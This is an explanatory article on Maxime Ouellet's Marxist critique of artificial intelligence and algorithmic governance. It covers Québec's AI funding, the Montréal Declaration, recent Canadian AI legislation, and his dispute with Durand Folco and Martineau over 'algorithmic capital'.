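# Maxime Ouellet's critical theory and the debates over AI safety and governance

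## Who Ouellet is and how he explains artificial intelligence

Maxime Ouellet is a social theorist and a professor at the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He studies the role of communication in capitalism's changes since the mid-twentieth century, and several of his articles since 2020 deal with artificial intelligence (AI). He explains AI as a product of capitalism, as Karl Marx analysed it, and of cybernetics, the science of control through information that mathematicians and engineers developed in the 1940s. He mainly asks what happens to a society's ability to govern itself when automated systems take over decisions that used to be made through language, law and politics.

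Ouellet and Éric Martin edited *La tyrannie de la valeur* ("The Tyranny of Value", 2014), a collection of debates on how to renew critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that runs from Marx through the Frankfurt School. In 2016 Ouellet published *La révolution culturelle du Capital*, a book on "cybernetic capitalism", by which he means capitalism that regulates society through information and feedback instead of through culture and politics. Reviewing the book in *De la pertinence de la pensée marxiste*, Blais (2017) admired its coherence but rejected its "system determinism" and complained that Ouellet used three of his central terms (fetishism, cybernetics and dialectic) too loosely. Ouellet then set out his theory of AI in two overlapping articles from 2021, *La dialectique ou l’organisation* and *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence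 artificielle*.

### Value and the pressure to automate

The theory starts from Marx's concept of value, which is narrower than usefulness or worth. Value is the abstract wealth that capitalist firms pursue, measured by labour time. Ouellet (2020) explains in *Marx et la critique de la technique* that this labour is abstract labour, meaning work of any kind, counted only as a quantity of average time. If a carpenter takes three hours to make a chair that others make in two, the chair has the value of two hours of labour.

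An example with invented figures, which ignores materials and the cost of machines, shows why this pushes firms to automate. Suppose many firms make chairs, a chair takes two hours of labour on average, and an hour of average labour is worth $20 on the market. A chair then sells for $40, and a firm whose workers put in 200 hours a day makes 100 chairs and takes in $4,000. Now one firm buys a machine that halves the labour in a chair, so its 200 hours yield 200 chairs. Because the average across the trade has hardly changed, the price stays at $40 and the firm takes in $8,000. Its rivals must buy the machine too or lose their customers when the price begins to drop. Once they all have it, the average is one hour and a chair sells for $20. With the same 200 hours of labour, each firm must now make and sell 200 chairs to take in the $4,000 it used to get from 100, and it can get ahead again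 only by buying a machine that reduces the labour further.

Employers as a class can still gain. If food and clothing also come to need half the labour, workers can produce the value of wages that buy the same goods in fewer hours, and employers keep the value produced in the rest of the working day. Marx called this relative surplus value, and Ouellet treats it as the motive that ties capitalism to machinery. Drawing on Marx's notebooks, he sees a contradiction here, because firms keep cutting the labour time in their products while labour time remains the measure of the value they seek.

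No one in the chair trade chose this race, and no owner can leave it and stay in business. Ouellet is close to value-form critique, a reading of Marx that centres on this kind of pressure. Its proponents criticise value itself as an impersonal form of domination, while other Marxists mainly criticise its unequal distribution. Ouellet therefore holds that workers would not escape the race merely by taking over the factories, and that technology is not neutral, because firms select and design machines under competitive pressure. Marx used the term fetishism for seeing only the machine and crediting it with a power that comes from the social relations around it.

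Ouellet connects this to the work of Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology. He argues that when competition forces every firm to adopt its rivals' methods, separate techniques merge into one universal system, which he identifies with Mumford's "megamachine". Mumford traced the megamachine back to Egypt under the pharaohs, where a strict hierarchy of people built the pyramids with very simple tools. Ouellet (2024) concludes in *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* that people must imagine and organise society as a machine before they can build technical machines. On this view, AI is a late product of a social order that already worked like a machine.

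Few economists accept the labour theory of value on which this explanation rests. Since the late nineteenth century, economists have generally explained prices by supply and demand, without giving labour time a special role. Some Marxists have also dropped the theory, including Michael Hardt, Antonio Negri, Carlo Vercellone and Yann Moulier-Boutang, whom Ouellet names as theorists of "cognitive capitalism". They hold that knowledge has replaced labour time as the source of value, because work on knowledge and communication extends beyond the factory and can't be measured by the hour. Ouellet replies that they confuse immaterial labour, which is a kind of work, with abstract labour, which is a way of counting work of every kind, and value with material wealth. His reply fairly corrects their reading of Marx, but it does not show that labour time governs the price of software.

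Part of the argument about AI holds even if Marx's theory of value is wrong. Firms would still rush to match a rival's lower costs, because in standard economics, too, competition drives the price down towards the new cost. But the argument needs Marx's theory for its stronger claim that a whole industry can double its output without gaining any value, so that growth becomes a compulsion with no end.

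### What he takes from Michel Freitag

Ouellet sides with Michel Freitag, a sociologist who taught at UQAM and saw modern political institutions as conditions of freedom. Ouellet thinks Marx came close to explaining everything by value, which would make law and the state little more than its instruments. In his reading, Marx treated ideology, politics and institutions as forms of alienation that derive from the commodity.

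Freitag's argument depends on the concept of mediation, which is the language, law or institution through which a society gives meaning and direction to what its members do. Language comes first, because it gives people a common world to act in. Modern societies added a second layer, made up of the state, law and science. These institutions stand at some distance from daily life, which lets a society examine its own conduct, argue in public about what that conduct should be, and fix the answer in a law that binds everyone. In older communities a master commanded his servants directly. A general law replaces the master's will with a rule that anyone can read, contest and campaign to repeal. Freitag called this modern achievement the "institutionalisation of the capacity to institutionalise".

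Ouellet accepts much of the argument of Moishe Postone, a leading interpreter of Marx on value, but objects that Postone recognises nothing outside capital and so has no norms a society could use to limit it. Drawing on Freitag gives Ouellet something to defend, because he can argue that value erodes the shared meanings and public rules by which people might have directed their society. It also gives him grounds to object to replacing law with computer code. Ouellet notes that people can explain a human language in that same language, and can therefore question the terms they are using, whereas code has no such capacity.

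Marx was less hostile to institutions than this contrast suggests, and Ouellet himself points to the pages of *Capital* that favour limits on the working day. Ouellet also acknowledges that Freitag's picture of modern law is an ideal type. Actual legislatures have often passed laws with little public reasoning and with much of the population excluded, so comparing the ideal of law with the practice of algorithms may exaggerate the loss.

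### From the corporation to the neural network

Ouellet ties the rise of AI to three "revolutions": managerial, cybernetic and neoliberal. The managerial revolution came with the large corporations of the early twentieth century, whose managers took over much of the coordination that markets had done. They also tried to manage demand. Drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Ouellet (2015) argues in *Cybercapitalisme et totalitarisme* that they did so because a firm that has invested huge sums in its technology runs too great a risk if it lets consumers decide what it should produce. Marketing departments so learned to watch customers and hold their attention, and Ouellet traces Google and Facebook's profiling to their methods. Following the Marxist writers John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney, he adds that the corporations generated more surplus than the economy could absorb.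 American military spending absorbed part of it, which he gives as one explanation for the first work on AI and for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Cybernetics developed in the same setting. It is based on feedback, in which a device measures the result of its last action, compares it with a target and corrects the next action, as a thermostat does. The military wanted help with decisions in complex environments, and cybernetics offered a single vocabulary of communication, command, control and information for soldiers, machines and organisations. In Ouellet's political reading, conflicts that Hegel and Marx expected people to resolve through reform or revolution became problems of adjustment inside a system. He relies on the historian Steve Joshua Heims, who described the American fear of Marxist ideas at the time and called the outlook of cybernetics "reductionist", "conservative"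 and "mechanistic".

Military money certainly shaped what researchers worked on, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed or what their mathematics can be useful for. Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, refused in a 1947 open letter to supply research that could help build guided missiles.

The neoliberal revolution concerns the market. In the 1930s and 1940s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist state could plan an economy by imitating a market. It would set the prices of capital goods by trial and error, raising or lowering them until supply met demand, and would tell its managers to price their products at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Friedrich Hayek answered that the knowledge such a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, that much of it is tacit, and that no central office could put it into figures. He argued that prices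 can coordinate these people by giving them the little information they need. According to Ouellet, this is when economists began to picture the market as a vast information machine, with individuals as its processors and more cognitive power than any political community. On this view, people cannot grasp society as a whole and direct it. Later economists concluded, as Hayek had not, that if the market is a kind of computer, experts can program it. Ouellet cites Alvin Roth, who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2012 for work on designing markets.

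Ouellet overstates the connection when he describes Hayek as refounding economics on cybernetic postulates. Hayek's ideas resemble Wiener's, but his article on the use of knowledge appeared in 1945, three years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*, so he is unlikely to have simply borrowed from Wiener. Blais's complaint about the loose use of "cybernetics" is partly justified here.

AI research split early into two schools, and Ouellet matches each with a form of business. Researchers in symbolic AI treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. Herbert Simon, one of their leaders, was also among the most influential theorists of management. He studied how people make decisions in large organisations, where no one can consider every option, a condition he called bounded rationality. Computers could help them decide. The practical result was the expert system, a program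 that reproduces a specialist's judgement as a chain of rules. Ouellet compares it with Taylorism, which broke manual work into small timed movements, because expert systems did the same to the knowledge of accountants, lawyers and managers. He also suggests, as a hypothesis, that Simon's thought expresses the hierarchical corporation of the post-war decades.

Specialists had to write the rules of expert systems by hand and rewrite them whenever something changed. The rival school, connectionism, aimed to automate that step as well. Its researchers work with neural networks, made of simple units that adjust their connections in response to examples, an idea that goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Interest revived at the end of the 1980s, but shortages of data and computing power held the method back until the large internet firms had both. Ouellet observed in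 2021 that connectionism's leading figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, worked closely with those firms. By then the hierarchical corporation had loosened into networks and platforms, companies that act as intermediaries between groups of users and take control of the data their exchanges produce. Connectionism's language of self-organisation suits these companies, much as rules and hierarchy suited the older kind.

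The resemblance between how firms and programs are organized is suggestive, but the best evidence in this history is that hand-written rules cost too much and the platforms owned the data and the computers. These facts are enough to explain why neural networks won. They support a limited version of Ouellet's thesis, that business conditions decided which of two existing ideas would flourish, but they do not show that capitalism produced the ideas.

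### Algorithmic governance

Ouellet calls the outcome of the three revolutions algorithmic governance. He defines it by a shift from power to control. Power is the capacity to set a common norm that guides what particular people do, while control is the capacity to act directly on conduct, without a political or legal step. He prefers "governance" to Michel Foucault's term "governmentality", partly because "governance" shares the Greek root *kubernêtes* (a ship's pilot) with "cybernetics".

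In practice, a firm or agency gathers data on what people do, uses algorithms to find patterns and predict what they will do next, and intervenes before they do it. It may issue a warning, set a price for one customer, or lay out a web page to steer visitors towards one link. Ouellet draws on the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's observation that such methods act on people's reflexes and bypass their understanding and will. A public rule leaves a visible gap between what it requires and what people do, and politics consists largely of argument about that gap. Ouellet argues that when a system fits a separate norm to each person and keeps adjusting it, there is no longer a common rule to argue about.

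His example is ecological crisis. In *Capitalisme cybernétique et gouvernance algorithmique à l'ère de l'Anthropocène* (2020), Ouellet maintains that algorithmic governance is presented as a way to "manage" environmental problems in real time, while it opens new ways for capital to grow. He mentions the World Bank's Open Data for Resilience Initiative, which uses large datasets to help populations withstand natural disasters, and volunteer networks that analyse social media during humanitarian emergencies. When a flood threatens, for example, an agency can combine rainfall readings with the movements of mobile phones, predict which streets will flood, and alert the people in them. These measures address the flood's effects, but changing its causes, which include greenhouse gas emissions and decisions to build on flood plains, requires a society to debate and pass laws.

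The distinction is sound, but it does not show that one activity displaces the other. A country can issue flood warnings and tax carbon in the same year, and the warnings save lives with or without the tax. To show displacement, Ouellet would need cases in which governments dropped or delayed a law because a predictive system seemed to make it unnecessary, and the programmes he lists do not include any. He is also too quick to take neural networks as proof that their makers have given up on understanding causes. He relies on a 2008 magazine essay by Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who claimed that masses of data had made theory obsolete. Many machine-learning researchers, including Bengio, have since worked on models of cause and effect.

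His argument about who controls these systems is stronger. It draws on Harold Innis, the Canadian economic historian who studied how media of communication sustain empires. Innis thought that every medium has a bias. Durable media such as stone and clay favour societies that look to tradition, while paper, which is easy to carry, favours expansion over large territories. He also thought that each new medium gives some group the chance to build a monopoly of knowledge, meaning control over the categories through which people understand reality. Ouellet sees such a monopoly in AI. Research in the field needs enormous computers and datasets, and a few American firms own both, so university scientists must work with these firms to stay at the front. This gives the firms influence over what counts as knowledge, and what can't be quantified tends to be ignored. His main example, a local one, is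 the publicly funded AI research at Montréal's universities and the campaign to win public acceptance for it, in which he includes the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI.

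## Québec's AI strategy and the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI

Ouellet tests his idea of a monopoly of knowledge on Montréal, where he works. The city's universities had strong research groups in neural networks, and from 2017 the governments of Canada and Québec spent heavily to turn that research into an industry. In *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, Ouellet reports that Québec's 2019 budget reserved C$320 million over five years for AI research, start-ups and an industrial cluster. He also cites IRIS, a left-leaning research institute in Montréal, whose researchers added up federal and provincial support since 2017. They counted C$639 million for technical infrastructure, such as data centres and wireless networks, and C$1.6 billion for laboratories, business incubators and the like. He also mentions C$950 million that the federal government announced in 2017 for "superclusters"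 in artificial intelligence.

He is wrong about the last figure. The C$950 million was for five superclusters, and only one of them, Scale AI in Montréal, was dedicated to AI. It received about C$230 million. The others worked on oceans, protein crops, advanced manufacturing and digital technology. The IRIS totals are also generous, since a fast wireless network serves much besides AI. The public commitment was still large. Québec's C$320 million, Scale AI's share and the C$125 million that Ottawa gave its national AI research strategy in 2017 total C$675 million.

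### Who gains from public research

Ouellet traces this spending to the financial crisis of 2008. Interest rates fell so low that investors looked for returns in technology, and they needed a reason to expect future profits there. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" gave them that reason, and university leaders took up the idea. Suzanne Fortier, then principal of McGill University, wrote in 2016 that universities and companies had to work together more than ever, and that students should take part in company research from their undergraduate years. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Thales invested in Montréal.

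Ouellet argues that the firms were moving the cost of early research onto the public. Governments pay to train researchers and run the laboratories, and the researchers publish their findings openly. The firms then patent the most promising results or hire the people who produced them. He calls this a "communisme du capital" (communism of capital), because companies favour sharing at the stage where it saves them money.

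Joëlle Pineau, a McGill computer scientist who also ran Facebook's laboratory in Montréal, told a newspaper in 2017 that the lab's aim was basic research, not better Facebook products. Ouellet's answer holds even if she was right, because firms that compete for scarce specialists gain from a larger supply of them, whatever they study.

Ouellet's point about hiring is convincing, but he names no patents. To show what the firms wanted, he cites an approving tweet about the superclusters by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A better example would have been Element AI, a Montréal start-up that raised money from Québec's public pension manager and the provincial government before the American company ServiceNow bought it in 2020. Even so, a foreign purchase does not prove that the public lost, because graduates pay taxes where they work and anyone can use published research, including small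 firms and hospitals. To show a loss, Ouellet would have to compare what Québec spent with what stayed there, which he does not do.

Innovation theorists described a "triple helix" in which the state, universities and industry grow increasingly alike, and others later added a fourth strand, made up of the media, culture and the public. Ouellet thinks Québec put this model into practice. Montréal International, an agency that courts foreign investors, advertised the city's way of life. He says that what he calls the "complexe médiatico-éthique" (media-ethics complex) ran a gigantic propaganda operation to make AI socially acceptable.

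He gives his evidence for this complex in a footnote. It consists of about ten special supplements on AI that universities paid for in the newspaper *Le Devoir* in a single year, and the Montréal Declaration, whose title he gets slightly wrong. Paid supplements are certainly promotion, but this is thin evidence for so large a charge.

Éric Martin, a philosopher and Ouellet's co-editor on *La tyrannie de la valeur*, provides better evidence in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* (2021). He reports that Montréal International used the Declaration and the city's ethics centres as selling points to AI investors. The founder of a Silicon Valley fund that opened in Montréal said that the city's interest in ethics would attract more talent than trying to compete on wages, where it could not win. The Declaration's text gives some indication of whether its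 writers intended it to promote the city.

### What the Declaration contains

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credits 18 writers. Most are academics in philosophy, law, computer science, health and design, and one teaches at UQAM, Ouellet's university. The list also includes Yoshua Bengio and Pineau, and gives Pineau's position at Facebook beside her name.

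Université de Montréal began work on the Declaration in November 2017 with a draft based on seven values. It then held 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and other participants by its own count. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who started the project, told a parliamentary committee that participants discussed invented scenarios from the near future and worked out what was at stake in them, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. There was also an online consultation, and some events took place in Paris and Brussels. This was a serious exercise, but a few hundred volunteers can only advise, because they have no mandate from the other eight million people in Québec.

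The final version of the Declaration has ten unranked principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. About sixty more specific clauses follow, and some go further than a reader of Ouellet or Martin would expect. Under these clauses, public authorities should open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone, unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. AI should help end domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge, and citizens should be able to deliberate on the objectives of important public systems and the limits of their use.

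However, the Montréal Declaration also states that when a reliable system causes harm while being used as intended, "it is not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used it. Ouellet's theory is largely about this kind of harm, caused by systems that do what their owners want, and the clause comes close to leaving no one accountable for it.

The preamble is just as mixed. It warns that the first danger of AI is the illusion that people can master the future through calculation, and it calls rule by algorithm "an old pipe dream". Both points are in line with Ouellet's critique. A few lines later, it expresses the hope that the principles will help cultivate "social trust" in AI systems, which is close to the purpose Ouellet accuses them of serving.

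The Declaration has no legal force. It describes itself as an "open guidance document" that others should revise as the technology changes, but adds that lawyers could interpret its principles in legal terms. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice from the Montréal research institute that Bengio then led, likewise describes it as a set of "ethical guidelines".

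### Ethics in place of politics

Ouellet and Martin gave a joint talk on AI ethics in November 2019, and Martin's article grew out of it. Their main objection comes from Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher who held that a free society is one that knowingly makes its own institutions and can remake them. In his essay "Le cache-misère de l'éthique" (a *cache-misère* is a good coat worn over shabby clothes), he asked why everyone had begun to talk about ethics.

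Castoriadis thought that ethics masked a loss of political capacity. After the workers' movement collapsed, people gave up on shaping society as a whole and withdrew into private life. Hiroshima and Auschwitz had also destroyed their easy trust in technical progress, but industrial societies could not imagine stopping it, so they set up ethics committees that responded to the public's fears without slowing it down. Plato and Aristotle had not separated the question of how to live from the question of which laws and institutions are best. Castoriadis compared ethics without politics to trying to live well in a badly built house, where makeshift repairs are the best anyone can manage.

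Martin applies this to Montréal. Ethicists ask how a self-driving car should choose between victims and how to keep prejudice out of an algorithm, but not whether anyone should build these systems. They take the development as given and add principles afterwards. He adds that events had already overtaken some of those principles. In 2018, the year the Declaration promised a just and equitable society, the oil company Suncor announced that it would cut about 500 truck drivers' jobs as it brought in autonomous trucks. He also doubts the ethicists' independence, because Dilhac worked closely with Bengio, became an associate member of Mila, and sat with him on the federal government's advisory council on AI.

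Both men call such ethicists "experts en transcendance" (experts in transcendence), a phrase they took from Michel Freitag. They use it jokingly to argue that if technical systems replace the shared language and laws that Freitag defended, a society's values no longer guide anything, and a specialist has to supply them from outside. In his 2021 article, Ouellet imagines people who hand their judgement to machines and then let ethicists decide which uses of the machines are good.

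In his 2024 article, *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, Ouellet traces the loss further back. He blames liberal individualism for dissolving the common world that political action needs, because liberals think of a person as existing before any society and as free when others leave him alone.

Dilhac's testimony to the committee contains the best reply from the Declaration's side. He said that parliaments should continue to make laws, and that the Declaration was meant as a basis for those laws. He compared it with the Helsinki Declaration on medical research, which is also non-binding. He also said that companies must stop wanting to write the ethical principles themselves, or the legislation, which is parliaments' job. Another participant made the same point in Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, under the heading "The solutions are political". Neither thought that ethics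 could replace politics. But Dilhac also argued that the public should be consulted because AI cannot be deployed without public trust, and that argument concedes part of Ouellet's case.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti described both sides of this kind of quarrel in a 2020 paper, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. Ethics washing is the use of moral language to look responsible and keep regulators away. Ethics bashing, which is common among critics, is the treatment of all moral philosophy as ethics washing. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way to examine policies, including those of the companies that borrow its vocabulary, so it need not compete with politics. Her criticism applies more to the joke about transcendence than to the argument behind it, since Martin grants that political revolt often starts in moral indignation and wants ethics and politics back together. Both he and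 Ouellet also need moral philosophy, because they assume that it is good for a society to govern itself.

A case in Martin's notes tests the dispute better than any of these texts. In 2020 Mila developed a COVID-19 contact-tracing app with advice from a group of ethicists that included three writers of the Declaration. One of them, Jocelyn Maclure, later became more critical of Mila. The federal government rejected the app, which Martin attributes to the amount of location, health and demographic data it would have collected. The ethicists did work alongside the developers, as Martin complains, but an elected government was still able to refuse the app despite their involvement.

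### What he would put in its place

Ouellet insists that none of this is inevitable. His own proposal is one sentence at the very end of the 2024 article, where he argues that the work he was reviewing should have looked to each society's "normativité concrète" (the norms people actually live by) for a basis on which that society could create institutions to protect itself from "technocapitalism". He cites the philosopher Nancy Fraser on Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who described how nineteenth-century societies defended themselves against the market with measures such as factory laws. If Ouellet has something similar in mind, he wants law to set limits on technology, and his defence of publicly debated law suggests that citizens should decide those limits together. He doesn't specify any institution, limit or procedure.

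Martin offers more. Following Freitag, he argues that a society would need to rank its values anew, make political bodies responsible for upholding them, limit both the economy and technology, and respond to the ecological crisis and the divide between North and South. He also recalls medieval guilds, which let craftsmen develop their techniques but kept the work within rules the community accepted. His proposal is still an outline, and a minister could not use it to decide whether to allow facial recognition in schools.

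A bigger problem than vagueness is that Québec voters elected the governments that funded AI, and many of those voters may value growth and convenience. Ouellet could answer that capitalism has already shaped their preferences, but then someone would have to decide which of a society's norms are authentic, and that person would resemble an expert in transcendence. Dilhac's position is stronger here because he argued that experts cannot settle such questions alone in a diverse society, and he at least had a method for consulting other people.

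### Binding rules in 2026

In 2022, the federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada's only attempt so far to pass a general AI law. The act would have placed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

The government has since taken up narrower measures. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, reports that Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an AI safety advocate, thought the bill's effect would depend heavily on how the government worked out the details. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, lists a new AI strategy among that month's measures, along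 with a privacy bill and a bill requiring social media platforms to ban children under 16. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that opposition politicians and independent experts found the 50-page strategy "very short on details".

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a conference in Montréal that the country would have a technology regulator with real powers. Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, reports that he also hinted at a decision that autumn on a new AI supercomputer. Promises of oversight still accompany public investment, much as they did in 2018.

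Since September 2023, Québec's private-sector privacy law has required a company to tell people when it makes a decision about them solely by automated means. On request, the company must give its reasons and the main factors and parameters behind the decision, and the person can present their case to an employee who can review it. The Declaration has a clause in nearly the same words. European data protection law is the more likely model for Québec's rule, but it is harder to argue that ethical principles take the place of law when a law so similar to the Declaration's clause followed it.

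Ouellet wrote the two articles before the 2026 bills, so his view of the bills can only be inferred. He would probably prefer a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 to Québec's right to an explanation, because the ban is the kind of common, publicly debated rule that he defends. The right to an explanation makes a company give reasons in ordinary language, but to one person at a time and after the decision.

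Rules built on risk scores would trouble Ouellet most. Before a Canadian federal department automates a decision about the public, its staff must fill in a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including a final decision by a human being. The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards in a comparable way, since a company that follows the official standards can presume that it has met the matching legal requirements. Ouellet would likely see these schemes as examples of what the French jurist Alain Supiot, whom he cites, calls "governance by numbers", in which experts' measurements replace political judgement. The score sets the conditions under which a department may use a system, usually after someone has already decided whether it should use one at all.

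This would be too harsh as a general verdict. Legislatures leave many decisions to technical experts, such as those who write building codes, and few people think this ends self-government. But delegation works for building codes because everyone agrees that houses should not collapse. People disagree about whether software should decide who receives welfare, and a questionnaire about risk cannot settle that disagreement.

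## The dispute over "Le Capital algorithmique" and English-language AI ethics

Ouellet explained much of his disagreement with other critics of AI by reviewing a book by two fellow critics of capitalism. Jonathan Durand Folco, of Saint Paul University in Ottawa, and Jonathan Martineau, of Concordia University in Montréal, published *Le Capital algorithmique* in 2023. They draw on Marx, as Ouellet does, and want a society beyond capitalism. In his 2024 article, *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, Ouellet grants that the book, with its 870 notes, is a monumental survey, but argues that Durand Folco and Martineau lack a theory of technology, mistake old features of capitalism for new ones and misunderstand neoliberalism.

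### What the book argues

Durand Folco and Martineau (2024) summarise the book in English in *Understanding a new age of algorithmic capital*. Their main thesis is that capitalism has entered a new stage in the last 15 to 20 years. Large datasets and machine learning combined with a business model based on extracting data, just as the crisis of 2007–08 weakened the older model. They call the result "algorithmic capital". Following Nancy Fraser, they treat capitalism as a whole social order that includes politics, household care and the use of nature, so their twenty theses range from gig work to policing and the rivalry between the United States and China.

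The most concrete part of their theory concerns work. In *Les quatre moments du travail à l'ère du capital algorithmique*, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) reject the forecast that automation will end work, and identify four kinds of labour behind digital systems. Congolese miners dig coltan, a mineral used in phones and computers, and factory workers in Shenzhen assemble the devices. Other people do the housework that keeps workers fed and rested. The fourth kind is online work, such as labelling pictures or correcting a program's mistakes for a few cents a task. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks, the median worker earned less than $2 an hour. Each new AI system needs more of this labour, and companies send much of it to poorer countries.

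Durand Folco and Martineau do not appear to have answered the review in print. The two sides did publish side by side that spring in *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), an issue of the left-wing Québec journal *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, whose editors presented them as opponents. According to the editors' summary, Martineau and Durand Folco's article, *Vers une théorie globale du capitalisme algorithmique*, argues that algorithms are changing capitalism as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Ouellet's article stresses how much of the change continues the capitalism of the post-war decades.

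### Is AI a capitalist technology?

Durand Folco and Martineau write in the book that the problem is the capitalist relations that surround AI and set much of its course, not AI in itself. Ouellet thinks this amounts to calling technology neutral. He relies on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's classification, which separates people who consider technology neutral, either because it advances by itself for everyone's benefit or because everything depends on how people use it, from those who think it carries values. In the second group, Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul saw modern technology as an independent system that turns nature and people into resources. Ouellet sides with the Frankfurt School, which agreed with much of this but traced the system to capitalism. He complains that the book dismisses Ellul, Mumford and others as determinists, meaning people who think technology shapes society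 and not the reverse.

In Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme, Ouellet calls AI a "specifically capitalist" technology. He argues that it completes the process by which capitalism turns human activity into abstract quantities, and that the need to produce more determines AI's uses in advance. He concludes that a post-capitalist society would have to be "postnumérique" (post-digital).

The history of cybernetics counts against such a strong conclusion. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile brought in the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help run its nationalised industries. Beer's project, Cybersyn, linked factories to Santiago by telex, and officials used the network to keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. If Ouellet answered that Cybersyn was still management by feedback, he would be objecting to technocracy, which socialist governments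 have also practised, rather than to something specific to capitalism.

His argument works better for particular systems than for AI as a whole. Suppose a warehouse uses software that ranks packers by speed and sends warnings to the slowest. If the workers took over the warehouse and kept the software, they would still get the warnings, because the software's designers made speed the target. A program that finds tumours in medical scans would be useful under almost any owner. Durand Folco and Martineau's view allows for both cases, since they say capitalism determines much of how AI develops.

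The two sides are also closer in practice than the review suggests. Ouellet notes that the book ends by recommending digital sobriety, which means using much less technology, and he calls this a form of degrowth. He ended his own 2021 article, *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, by hoping that society could turn communication technologies back into instruments and subject them to common norms, which would be impossible if capitalism were permanently built into them.

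### Do users create value?

Durand Folco and Martineau count rating a restaurant on Google Maps as work. Following the sociologist Antonio Casilli, they find three kinds of value in the rating: it sorts information for other users, it adds to a store of data that Google can make money from, and it can help train algorithms. They acknowledge that scholars dispute whether this is labour, but think it can be useful to treat it that way, even when people enjoy it.

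Ouellet replies that they confuse creating value with capturing it. Marx measured value by labour time, and copying a file takes almost none, so data and algorithms have almost no value, however much money they bring in. That money has to come from value workers produced elsewhere. If a carmaker spends $1 million of its profits on Facebook advertisements, for example, Facebook receives part of what the car workers produced. Ouellet calls this rent, the income a firm gets by controlling access to something others need.

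Ouellet argues that the technology giants' wealth consists mainly of intangible assets, which are claims on future income, such as patents, brands and data. He cites an estimate that such assets make up 95% of the value of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The idea comes from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who described in 1904 how corporations used intangible assets to raise their market value. American law later encouraged this. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it much easier to patent publicly funded research, and looser rules let pension funds invest in firms that had patents but no income. After 2008, personal data became the main new asset. On this point Ouellet draws on Kean Birch of York University in Toronto, who studies how firms turn parts of social life into assets.

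Ouellet is right about Marx. No one employs the person who rates a restaurant, and no competitor forces her to do it faster, so her time does not count towards the average that determines value. He does make a slip when he defines a commodity's value as the time it takes to reproduce labour power. In Marx, that time is the value of the worker's capacity to work.

But Ouellet exaggerates the disagreement. Martineau and Durand Folco also say that platforms leave others to produce value and then try to capture it, and they accept that rent is very important. They object that theorists of rent pay too little attention to production. Ouellet, for his part, says that the technology giants' subcontractors overexploit their workers, who do produce value, so the dispute is really about whether unpaid users produce it too.

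Whether firms profit from value that users create or from rent matters for policy even if Marx was wrong. If users create the value, the obvious remedy is to pay them, as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed in 2019 with his "data dividend". If firms mostly collect rent, it makes more sense to weaken their control through competition law or limits on the data they can hold. Rent is the better guide, because one person's data is worth very little and the profit comes from controlling the whole collection.

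Ouellet's interest in rent also explains why he changed his mind about "technofeudalism". The economist Cédric Durand argued in *Techno-féodalisme* (2020) that platforms live off other people's production, much as feudal lords did. In 2021 Ouellet cited Durand when he described platforms as charging rent on what their users say to one another, and wrote of a "reféodalisation" (refeudalisation) of public space. In 2024 he agreed with Durand Folco and Martineau that the thesis was "problématique". He now traced the rents to capitalism itself, arguing that as machines reduce the labour in each product, firms fight harder over the value that remains.

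The review does not mention that he had used Durand's thesis himself. His position changed less than it seems, though, because he kept the account of rent and dropped only the comparison with feudalism. That comparison was the weak part of the thesis, since feudal lords did not have to satisfy shareholders or outspend their rivals on research.

### Have algorithms replaced neoliberalism?

Durand Folco and Martineau argue that the algorithm is now capitalism's organising principle. In their view, this form of capitalism builds on the finance-led neoliberalism of about 1980 to 2008 and goes beyond it. They point out that algorithms assign work, control how it is done and determine what people see online. Firms compete over them, and police forces, hospitals and schools use them.

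Ouellet sees all this as the fulfilment of neoliberalism. He objects that the authors know only its public slogans, such as free trade and deregulation. Following the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, he looks for neoliberalism's core in the philosophy that Hayek and his allies wrote for a small elite, in which the market is an information machine. In his view, algorithmic governance puts that idea into practice.

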